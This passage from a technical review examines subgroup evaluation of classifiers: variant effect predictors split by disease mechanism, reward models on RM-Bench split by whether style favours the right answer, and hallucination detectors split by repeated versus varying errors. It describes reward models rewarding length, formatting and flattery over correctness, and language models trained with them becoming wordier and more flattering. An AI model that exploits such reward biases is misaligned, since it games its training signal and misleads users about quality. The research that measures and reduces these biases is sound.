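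Conservation can even make a harmful mutation look harmless. The A53T mutation in alpha-synuclein, a brain protein, replaces alanine with threonine and can cause Parkinson's disease. When Livesey and Marsh compared 1,051 related sequences, 401 had threonine at that position and only 84 had alanine. All five predictors they tested that use no human genetic data rated the mutation as relatively harmless. Livesey and Marsh suggest that selection against it may have been weak because the disease starts after people have had children. Predictors trained on clinical labels did somewhat better, but their scores were still inconclusive.

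So labels can help, and having too few gain-of-function and dominant-negative examples may add to the gap in predictors that use labels. Gerasimavicius and colleagues tested finished programs and did not retrain any with more of these examples, which would have measured the effect directly.

A weak signal can also make labels scarce, because researchers are less likely to investigate a harmful mutation that predictors score low, and so it is less likely to enter the databases used to train the next predictor. Badonyi and Marsh found some indirect support for this. In dominant genes with no reported mechanism, the harmful mutations were structurally more like gain-of-function and dominant-negative mutations than loss-of-function ones. They think this is partly because the first two types are harder to predict and to study in the laboratory.

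### What more labels could add

More labels would help most if they added evidence that current predictors lack. One candidate is where harmful mutations lie relative to each other. Damage in many places can stop a protein from working, but mutations in only a few places may be able to make it overactive. Gerasimavicius and colleagues measured clustering with a ratio that is about 1 when disease positions are spread randomly through the protein's structure and higher when they cluster. Disease positions were significantly more clustered in gain-of-function and dominant-negative genes than in haploinsufficient ones.

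The gene KCTD1 had a high ratio of 1.90, but the team's procedure had not assigned it a mechanism. The team searched the literature and found several papers that described its disease as dominant-negative. But the ratio can only be calculated for genes with several known disease mutations, so it is little help with a newly discovered disease gene.

Badonyi and Marsh combined clustering, stability and other information about each gene to tell loss of function from the other mechanisms. The method's AUROC was 0.889 for 172 genes with harmful mutations at three or more positions, and 0.937 for the 47 genes with ten or more. The genes differ between the two tests, so the comparison is only suggestive. The task also differs from predicting whether a mutation is harmful, because the method starts with mutations already known to be harmful.

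Some newer models train directly on mechanism labels. PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, describes MissION, which learned to distinguish gain from loss of function using 3,176 mutations in ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through cell membranes. *Learning sequence to predict gain- or loss-of-function variants* presents ClearVariant, which makes the same distinction for harmful mutations in many genes. These models could help doctors choose a treatment. But ClearVariant only classifies mutations already assumed to be harmful, so good results on that task don't mean that it would find the harmful mutations other predictors miss.

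Labels can also come from laboratory measurements. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (2025) introduces FuncVEP, a family of predictors trained only on such measurements, and reports that it beat 47 existing predictors on clinical and laboratory benchmarks. Whether this helps with the harder mechanisms depends on what the experiments measure. Gerasimavicius and colleagues cite an experiment that measured how much of the protein PTEN was present in cells. It detected mutations that made the protein unstable but missed the known dominant-negative ones, and more measurements of the same kind would not fix that.

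Better inputs can improve a predictor without new labels. Dominant-negative mutations often lie where proteins touch each other (45% did in the 2022 data). When the team gave FoldX the structure of the whole protein complex instead of a single protein, its AUROC for these mutations rose by about 0.05.

### How solid is the gap?

Labelling whole genes is crude, because one gene can cause different diseases by different mechanisms. Badonyi and Marsh estimate that loss of function is combined with another mechanism in 43% of dominant genes with more than one disease, and in 49% of genes with both a dominant and a recessive disease. But only about a quarter of genes with harmful missense mutations have more than one disease, so the problem probably affects around a tenth of these genes. Wrong labels would also tend to mix the groups and make the gap look smaller than it is.

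Gerasimavicius and colleagues checked their results on a separate dataset, for which other researchers had used text mining of the scientific literature to label individual mutations as gain or loss of function. Of its 797 genes, 76 had mutations of both kinds, and even within the same gene, gain-of-function mutations tended to change stability less. This strongly supports the FoldX result, because differences between genes can't explain it. The 45 predictors' results on this dataset were also similar to the original ones, even though fewer than half of the genes in that test were in the original data. The evidence for dominant-negative mutations is weaker because the dataset did not label them separately. The team used loss-of-function mutations in dominant genes without evidence of haploinsufficiency as a rough substitute.

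The predictors trained on disease labels may have had some of the test mutations in their training data, so their AUROCs are probably too high. The gap between the groups could be too large or too small, depending on which group overlapped more with the training data. FoldX, DeepSequence and the substitution matrices don't have this problem.

The choice of benign variants has a large effect on AUROC. Healthy people can carry one copy of a mutation that causes a recessive disease, so gnomAD contains some harmful mutations. When the team counted a variant in a recessive gene as benign only if someone in gnomAD had it in both copies of the gene, FoldX's AUROC for these genes rose from 0.71 to 0.77. They used this stricter rule when comparing mechanisms, which exaggerates the lead of recessive genes. The rule did not apply to haploinsufficient genes, so the comparison between them and the other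 dominant genes is fairer.

Benign variants may also be harder to classify in some genes than in others. In a gene where only overactivity causes disease, healthy people can carry mutations that disable the protein. A predictor may give those mutations high scores, which count as errors and lower its AUROC. In the gene CPA1, for example, some gain-of-function mutations contribute to pancreatitis, while loss of function is usually harmless. *Making sense of missense* (2024) reports that AlphaMissense, a predictor from Google DeepMind, often labelled CPA1 mutations as pathogenic when they reduced the protein's normal activity. It had detected real damage to the protein, but that damage doesn't cause pancreatitis.

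### How common are the harder mechanisms?

Badonyi and Marsh attribute 48% of the diseases in dominant genes to gain-of-function or dominant-negative mutations. The mix depends on the type of gene:

| Dominant diseases in genes with | Loss of function | Gain of function | Dominant-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant disease | 54.6% | 23.8% | 21.6% |
| Several dominant diseases | 48.1% | 32.5% | 19.3% |
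| Both dominant and recessive diseases | 9.9% | 53.6% | 36.5% |

(The 48% covers exclusively dominant genes, so it leaves out the last row.)

The low figure of 9.9% makes sense. People with one disabled copy of a recessive disease gene are usually healthy, so a dominant disease in the same gene probably has another mechanism.

These figures are estimates from a model, not counts of experimentally confirmed mechanisms. The model uses mildness and clustering as signs of gain-of-function or dominant-negative effects, so it would be circular to cite the 48% as evidence that such mutations are mild. Some loss-of-function mutations are also mild. The PAX6 mutation, for instance, stops the protein from binding DNA without necessarily unfolding it. The estimates cover only diseases with missense mutations at three or more positions, and they count each disease once, however many patients have it.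 Still, the harder mechanisms are clearly too common to treat as exceptions.

### AlphaMissense and other recent predictors

AlphaMissense did not train on clinical labels, although its developers tuned it with data on which variants occur in human populations. Rastogi, Chung and colleagues tested it on mutations that entered disease databases after October 2021 and measured an AUROC of 0.88 (*Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, 2025). That score could combine an AUROC of 0.92 for loss-of-function mutations with 0.80 for the two harder kinds, if the harder kinds made up a third of the harmful mutations and every kind was compared with the same benign variants.

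There is much less direct evidence on mechanism for AlphaMissense than for the older predictors. *Truncating variants reveal functional divergence of the SAMD9 and SAMD9L paralogues* (2026) examines 50 mutations in two related genes. AlphaMissense and two other predictors gave broadly overlapping scores to gain- and loss-of-function mutations, but every mutation fell below the usual threshold for at least one of the three predictors. This sample is too small to show whether AlphaMissense has closed the gap between the two types of mutation in general.

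*Image-based, pooled phenotyping reveals multidimensional, disease-specific variant effects* (2025) compares AlphaMissense, EVE and REVEL with images of cells carrying different mutations. The predictors' scores correlated well with the overall effects of PTEN mutations in stem cells (0.69 to 0.83), but less well with those of mutations in lamin A, a protein of the cell nucleus (0.33 to 0.36). The correlation with how much lamin A clumped together was only about 0.2. Clumping is one way a protein can do harm without simply losing its function. It is hard to know from two proteins how general this difference is.

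Splitting the test data in other ways can miss poor performance on mutations with a particular mechanism. *Analysis of AlphaMissense data in different protein groups and structural context* (2024) found consistent performance across various categories of protein, except where data were sparse or poor, but each category can contain mutations of all three mechanisms.

In *Assessing variant effect predictors and disease mechanisms in intrinsically disordered proteins*, Fawzy and Marsh (2025) instead split mutations by whether they lay in a folded part of the protein or a disordered part, which has no fixed shape. Nearly all of the 33 predictors they tested, including AlphaMissense, had their highest AUROC in disordered regions. But with one threshold for all regions, nearly all of them detected a smaller share of the harmful mutations in disordered regions. Positions in these regions are less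 conserved, so harmful and harmless mutations both get lower scores. Most of the harmless ones are easy to recognise, which raises the AUROC, but many harmful ones fall below the threshold. Lower thresholds for disordered regions recovered many of these harmful mutations with a fairly small increase in false alarms.

There is also some evidence that recent predictors give very high scores to certain gain-of-function or dominant-negative mutations. *Integrating 730,947 exome sequences with clinical literature improves gene discovery* (2026) compares how often variants occur in gnomAD with how often they would be expected to occur if natural selection had not removed any. The ratio was 0.55 for variants likely to disable a gene copy and 0.28 for the 1% of missense variants that AlphaMissense scored as most harmful, which suggests that many of these missense variants are worse than losing a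 copy. A dominant-negative or gain-of-function effect could explain that, and the difference disappeared in haploinsufficient genes, where losing one copy is already harmful. This doesn't rule out a gap in performance between mechanisms, because the top 1% excludes any harmful mutations that AlphaMissense missed.

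## Reward models, split by whether style favours the right answer

Mutations that cause disease in different ways also differ in which genes they affect and how well people have studied them, so the cause of a performance gap between groups is hard to isolate. Text is easier to control, because a researcher can write the same answer in a plain style and an impressive one, then check whether a classifier still marks it as correct. Researchers have done this with reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training.

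### How reward models learn, and how their errors spread

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, the reward. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the one that people preferred. If the preferred response gets a reward of r₁ and the other gets r₂, the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

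Equal rewards give P = 50%, and a lead of one point gives P = 73%. Training makes P as high as possible for the labelled choices by minimising the average of −log P.

The reward model then stands in for human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses and the user sees the one with the highest score.

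Both methods favour anything that raises the score, including the reward model's mistakes. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with an existing reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The average response grew from 274 words to 331, and an AI judge rated the responses as more needlessly wordy. Their quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

The bias towards length starts in the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs in public preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. One likely reason is that length is the best available tie-breaker. When nothing else separates two responses, always choosing the longer one matches the human choice about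 60% of the time, compared with only 52% if the model chooses it 60% of the time.

### Nine comparisons from one prompt

Older tests of reward models often took the good response from a strong language model and the bad one from a weaker model. A reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from correctness. It has 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 228 for code, 529 for maths and 441 for safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, and in most cases OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both.

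For chat, the team got GPT-4o to put factual errors into its own answers, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong, using known solutions and automatic tests of the code. The safety prompts include 284 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 157 harmless ones that it should answer even though they sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

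GPT-4o tends to write long answers with headings and bullet points. The team had it remove the formatting to make a second version of each answer, then summarise that to make a third. Comparing three versions of the right answer with three versions of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

- Easy: the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
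- Hard: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

As with the HANS sentence pairs, the stratifying variable is whether a shortcut gives the right answer.

In one of the team's examples, the right answer is that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is that it illustrates quantum entanglement. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to the right answer, 4.47 to the wrong one, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one. The extra length raised the wrong answer's score by 0.19, much more than the 0.01 gap between the right answer and the shorter wrong one.

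To fill in the whole matrix, suppose that length adds the same 0.19 to the right answer and that formatting adds another 0.10 to either answer:

| | Wrong, concise (4.47) | Wrong, detailed (4.66) | Wrong, formatted (4.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise (4.48) | normal: correct | hard: incorrect | hard: incorrect |
| Right, detailed (4.67) | easy: correct | normal: correct | hard: incorrect |
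| Right, formatted (4.77) | easy: correct | easy: correct | normal: correct |

The model gets six of the nine comparisons right, or 67%. It scores 100% on the easy and normal comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. It ranks the right answer first whenever the styles match, so it does detect the error, but the error lowers the score so little that any difference in style outweighs it.

A hard-split accuracy below 50% therefore means that style outweighs correctness in more than half of the hard comparisons. The overall score is a poor guide to this because it is the unweighted average of the three splits, each of which contributes three of the nine comparisons. Accuracy gained from a style bias on the easy split can offset accuracy lost on the hard one.

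### The 2024 results

The RM-Bench team tested nearly 40 reward models. These are four of the top 20, including the overall leader:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% | 63.5% |

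Thirteen of the top 20 reward models scored below 50% on the hard split. The top-ranked model's accuracy on that split was 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code.

SOLAR had the highest hard-split score in the top 20 but scored even lower on the easy split, so it seems biased towards plain answers. A program that always picked the plainer answer would score 100% on hard and 0% on easy. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits, so the hard score can only be interpreted alongside the other two.

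### Changing the weight of each training pair

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried to remove style bias by changing how much each training pair counts. They used 74,508 preference pairs and a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The method has four steps:

1. Train the reward model in the usual way.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of it that still fit the training data well. For each version, record the loss on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split.
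3. Calculate how the losses vary together. If the versions with a low loss on some training pair also tend to have a low loss on the hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve hard-split accuracy. The researchers call this predicted response a susceptibility.
4. Choose a target, in this case a higher loss on easy and a lower loss on normal and hard. Solve for the weights that should produce it, and train again with those weights.

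About 5% of the pairs came out with a negative weight. For these, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

Averaged over five training runs, accuracy changed as follows:

| Category | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Maths | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
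| Safety, harmful requests | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| All | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the hard split and fell by 14.0 on the easy split. The average of the three splits barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, so anyone looking only at the average would think the new weights had almost no effect.

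We should expect some loss on the easy split. The model scores about 70% on normal, so a version with no style bias would score about 70% on easy too, and the rest of the original 87.6% came from style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also found that existing methods consistently lost accuracy on easy as they gained it on hard. Its own method mostly avoided the loss, although one of its reward models got slightly worse on hard.

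The loss was harmful in only some categories. In chat, the three scores were fairly close together afterwards, as intended. The code scores hardly changed. Before the reweighting, the model chose the right code only 52.2% of the time when the styles matched, so removing style bias completely would bring the hard score to only about 52%. Raising it further would require a model that is better at spotting wrong code.

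The new weights hurt performance on harmless requests that sound alarming. The right response to these requests is a full answer, and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually shorter. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of the harm to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a refusal less than half its length. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When they set those weights back to 1 and trained again, the drop on the easy split for harmless requests shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on the hard split rose from 14.2 points to 14.6.

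They also tried a finer target, with a separate loss for each split in each of the five categories. Hard-split accuracy rose by 10.2 points, while easy-split accuracy fell by only 5.6 points overall and 1.7 for harmless requests. But accuracy on a different test, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, so the gains on it are probably overstated. RewardBench 2 is a better check, though not fully independent, because they looked at it when choosing their settings.

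Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics chip, but the weights could be reused. They raised hard-split accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, but by only 2.8 on a Llama model. *SteerRM* (2026) gets similar gains with much less computing and no retraining by suppressing features related to formatting while the reward model runs. It raised hard-split accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points across six reward models.

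### The best hard-split scores

The highest published scores are far above those of these repaired models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models on preference pairs that people and language models had checked:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, extended data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
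| Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |

Seven of the eight models, including the last three in the table, used the same 26 million pairs. The top model also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed. In a separate experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve results, which supports the team's view that careful checking matters more than quantity. But training data can't explain all the differences in score, since two models of the same size trained on the same pairs scored 86.5% and 70.1%.

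*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the Llama-3.1-8B version led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in early 2026. The study also found persistent biases in the five reward models it examined, including this one, so the model's high hard-split score does not mean it is free of bias.

Many newer reward models do much worse. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) replaces the part of a reward model that turns a response into a score. On the small Phi-3.5-mini, this raised the overall RM-Bench score from 58.0% to 59.8%, while hard-split accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. The versions built on Qwen3 scored about 43% on the hard split. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to write out the important differences between two answers before choosing. The paper reports an overall score of 76.1% and calls it the best among open models, but its comparison leaves out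 Skywork-Reward-V2, whose best model averages 96.0%. It breaks the result down by subject and not by split, so readers can't tell how much style bias remains.

Hard-split scores from different papers are not always comparable. The official score weights the four subject areas equally, while Liu, Miao and colleagues weight every prompt equally, so safety, the easiest area, counts for a third of the total instead of a quarter. Their results for RM-Mistral-7B average 44.6% when weighted by prompt and 37.8% when weighted by area. The Skywork team seems to have weighted by prompt too, because its 59.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model is close to the 60.0% that Liu, Miao and colleagues found, whereas the official weighting gives 54.9%. The 93.5% may therefore be slightly high compared with the 2024 scores.

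### Does a better hard-split score mean a better trained model?

There is fairly good evidence that reducing a reward model's style bias makes the language model trained with it less wordy, but much weaker evidence that it improves quality in other ways.

The most direct test is by Liu, Miao and colleagues, who edited only the final layer of RM-Mistral-7B to reduce the influence of features such as length and confident wording. Its hard-split accuracy rose from 44.6% to 55.4%. They then trained two language models with the original reward model and with the edited one:

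| Language model | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needless wordiness | Flattery | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both language models became less wordy and less flattering, but only one improved in quality. The two versions of the reward model differ only in the edit, so the edit must cause any consistent difference. The experiment covers one reward model and two small language models, and an AI judge gave the ratings.

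The original RM-Bench paper compared four reward models with the language models trained using them. Language models showed less style bias when their reward models had higher hard-split accuracy in chat. Across tests of maths, code and safety, the correlation between benchmark score and trained performance was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. With only four reward models, 0.55 could easily be chance (p = 0.07). The paper used normal-split accuracy for code, so the correlation does not reflect the hard split alone.

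Larger comparisons of reward-model accuracy in general disagree on how well it predicts the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a correlation of 0.77 between its measures and human preferences for the trained models. It also suggests that a reward model's lower-bound performance may predict the outcome better than its average, which would be a reason to look at the hard split. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak correlation in artificial experiments, and reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy is a good guide for best-of-N selection, but that it is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, where the result also depends on the training setup.

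*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers one explanation. During RLHF, the reward model scores only responses written by the language model being trained. If those differ a lot from the benchmark's responses, benchmark accuracy can be misleading. RM-Bench's responses come mostly from GPT-4o, and many of the wrong ones contain errors that the benchmark's creators deliberately introduced.

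Performance on the hard split may not carry over to other pairs where style and quality conflict. Liu, Miao and colleagues collected 1,000 real comparisons in which users had preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. Of the five reward models they tested, the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model had the best hard-split accuracy, at 60.0%, but it matched the users' choices only 22.9% of the time. Another model scored 58.3% on the hard split and matched the users' choices 50.7% of the time. Careless votes may explain some of the mismatch, and they are probably more common in pairs chosen because the user went against the usual preference for length. But all five models were scored against the same votes, so careless voting can't easily explain why two models with nearly equal hard-split scores differed by 28 points in how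 often they matched users.

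## Hallucination detectors, split by whether the error repeats

RM-Bench comes with the right answers, so its users can tell when a reward model has preferred a wrong one. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question usually has nothing to check the reply against, and language models write false answers as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations, and they have built detectors that try to flag them without looking anything up. (Deliberate falsehoods are a separate problem with their own detectors.)

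Many of these detectors rely on consistency. A language model generates its words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers. These detectors collect several answers to the same question and flag those that vary as possible hallucinations. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) was an early example, and it works even without access to the model's internals.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a version that compares meanings instead of wording. It samples ten answers and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates

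entropy = −(sum over clusters of p × log p)

where p, in the simplest version, is the share of the answers in a cluster. Ten answers with one meaning have an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.79. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.69.

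Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors. When they asked a model what the drug sotorasib targets, for example, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They warned that the method does not help when a model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

### Repeated and varying errors

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that limitation matters. The researchers asked four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, every question three times, using questions from the public sets TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write their answers from left to right. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over many steps.

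The team counted a question as an error if none of the three answers contained the right one. They called the error "Ghost" (repeated) if at least two answers matched and "Flickering" (varying) if all three differed. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, LLaDA answered baseball all three times, but the correct answer is football. When asked who composed "The Mission", it gave "various", James Horner and The Doors, but the composer was Ennio Morricone.

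The detector's score for a question was the disagreement among its three answers. Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, its AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.55 for repeated errors and between 0.80 and 0.96 for varying ones. These are the results for TriviaQA:

| Model | Errors that repeat | AUROC, repeated | AUROC, varying | AUROC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 77.4% | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.61 |
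| Qwen2.5 | 76.9% | 0.515 | 0.948 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.5% | 0.546 | 0.927 | 0.67 |
| Dream | 30.3% | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.77 |

### Why the detector looks better on Dream

The last column follows from the others by the weighting formula, since both groups of errors share the same negatives (the correct answers):

LLaDA: 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.61

Dream: 0.303 × 0.511 + 0.697 × 0.881 = 0.77

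The detector's total score is much higher on Dream than on LLaDA entirely because the two models have different mixes of repeated and varying errors. Its score on repeated errors is about the same for both models, and its score on varying errors is lower for Dream. If Dream's errors repeated as often as LLaDA's, the detector's total score on Dream would be 0.59.

The team gave both models the same 600 questions, so harder questions can't explain the different mix of repeated and varying errors. There were 347 questions that both models got wrong. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated the same wrong answer while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. For example, when asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA gave *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers.

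The higher total still matters to someone using Dream with these settings, since the detector would catch more of its errors. But the mix of repeated and varying errors can change with the settings. More random sampling makes any model's answers vary more, and the team tried only one sampling configuration per model. The mix also depends on what counts as a match. Darshan and colleagues first matched answers by shared words. When they required each answer to imply the other, the repeated share of LLaDA's TriviaQA errors fell from 77.4% to 43.8%. They say the order of the models stayed the same, but on PopQA LLaDA went from the highest repeated share to the third highest. Dream had the lowest share throughout.

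As models improve, a detector's aggregate score may fall even if its score on each group stays the same. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors, which are harder to detect, therefore make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

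### A gap that the split creates

Much of the 0.35 to 0.46 difference between the groups comes from how the team defined them, so it is weaker evidence that repeated errors are harder to detect than its size suggests. The team split the errors by how well the answers agreed, then tested a score that measures how much they disagree. The correlation between the two measures was between 0.94 and 1.00 in absolute value.

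With three samples, the problem is easy to see. An error counts as varying only if all three answers differ, which gives it the highest possible disagreement. It can tie with a correct question but never score lower than one. If q is the share of correct questions whose three answers also all differ, then

AUROC for varying errors = 1 − q/2

LLaDA's 0.963 on TriviaQA means that q is about 7%. The figure describes the correct questions and contains no information about the errors.

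Even a useless detector shows a gap under a split of this kind. If a detector gives every question a random score between 0 and 1, its AUROC is 0.50. If the errors are then split into those that scored above 0.5 and those that scored below, an error from the upper group scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly answered question 75% of the time, and an error from the lower group does so 25% of the time. The gap in AUROC between the groups is 0.50, larger than any in the study. This is circular stratification, which means splitting a test set by a quantity so closely related to the score under test that a gap is bound to appear.

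The same effect explains how AUROC on repeated errors can fall below 0.5. The team sorted the errors by consistency but left the correct questions unsorted. A question counted as correct if at least one of its three answers was right, so some correct questions had three different answers, which no repeated error can have. For Dream on HotpotQA, answers varied more on the correct questions than on the repeated errors, and the AUROC was 0.34.

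### How much of the gap survives

Darshan and colleagues recognised the circularity and treated the raw gap as a description of the detector, not as independent evidence. They then kept the two groups of errors fixed and changed the score in two ways.

The first remedy was to measure how much the full responses varied, without using the extracted answers that had defined the groups. One version compared the words in the responses and another compared their meanings, using a separate program that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The second remedy was stricter and used only one response at a time. A diffusion model fixes the words of its answer at different steps, with more or less confidence, and the team trained a simple classifier to spot errors from that record. These are the results for LLaDA on TriviaQA:

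| Score | AUROC, repeated | AUROC, varying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between answers | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Variation in words | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Variation in meaning | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Record of a single response | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

Across all 12 combinations, the gap was 0.13 to 0.29 for words and 0.08 to 0.26 for meaning. These scores are still not independent of the split, because responses that give the same answer tend to share words and meaning too. In a further test on LLaDA, the team sampled 18 responses to each of 50 questions per dataset, used half to form the groups and scored the other half. The gap in meaning was 0.29 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on HotpotQA, but only 0.02 on PopQA. Using separate samples prevents chance variation in one sample from affecting both the group and the score, but both still measure how much the model varies on that question.

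The single-response test is the best evidence because its score does not depend on comparing samples. For LLaDA, the gap was 0.09 to 0.12 and statistically significant on all three question sets. For Dream, it was 0.04 to 0.16 and significant only on PopQA. Scores on repeated errors were 0.60 to 0.79 in this test, so these errors can be detected, though not by looking for disagreement between samples.

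The earlier study by Tan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They counted an error as repeated only if all 15 samples agreed with the model's first choice. Semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on the rest, but this comparison is as circular as the one above. They also tested detectors that do not compare samples. These used the probability of the answer's words, the model's own rating of its answer, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. For these detectors, the gap between scores on repeated errors and on other errors was 0.06 to 0.23. The probes had some of the smallest gaps and still scored 0.69 to 0.86 on repeated errors.

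Another way to remove the bias is to sort the correct answers as well. In the random-number example, comparing low-scoring errors with low-scoring correct answers brings the AUROC back to 0.50. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, built such a test set by keeping only questions that a model answered consistently, whether rightly or wrongly. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 to 0.71 on it, which is poor but better than guessing. Their own detector, which scored 0.70 to 0.78, adds a little noise to the numbers that represent the question and measures how much the gradient changes (the direction in which further training would push the model's weights). The idea is that a memorised error is less stable than a well-supported fact. The detector needs access to the model's weights, and the team acknowledge that it may also flag rare facts.

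Taken together, these tests support a gap of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, not 0.4.

### Choosing a variable that does not depend on the score

In general, we should be able to assign every case to its group without using the score under test or anything calculated from the same measurements. The variables in the earlier sections meet this condition. A radiologist can see a chest drain, and a researcher can look up whether an epitope was in the training data, without running the classifier.

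The variable may well be related to the score, as chest drains were in the pneumothorax test. It matters whether that relationship comes from the classifier or from how someone drew the groups. Repeating the split with random scores, as above, measures the gap that the procedure creates on its own.

The safest approach is to build the variable into the test data. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, wrote faulty responses of several kinds and fed them to Llama 3.1. They then tested three measures of its internal state:

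| Measure | Irrelevant response | Self-contradictory response | Response cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Attention score | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The AUROCs of 0.03 and 0.08 mean that the first two measures scored self-contradictory responses as less suspicious than correct ones nearly every time. The split can't have caused this, because the researchers decided what was wrong with each response before measuring anything. The high scores are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer of the network did best on the test. The invented responses may also differ from a model's natural mistakes.

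If the groups have to come from the model's behaviour, the detector should at least not see the responses that define them. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded each question up to 30 times and separated errors that some rewording corrected from errors that none did. The detectors saw only the original question. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 36% of the correctable errors and 34% of the persistent ones, so there was almost no gap. But a persistent error need not be a repeated one, because a model can give a different wrong answer each time. (The team call persistent errors "confabulations", the word that Farquhar's team use for arbitrary ones.)

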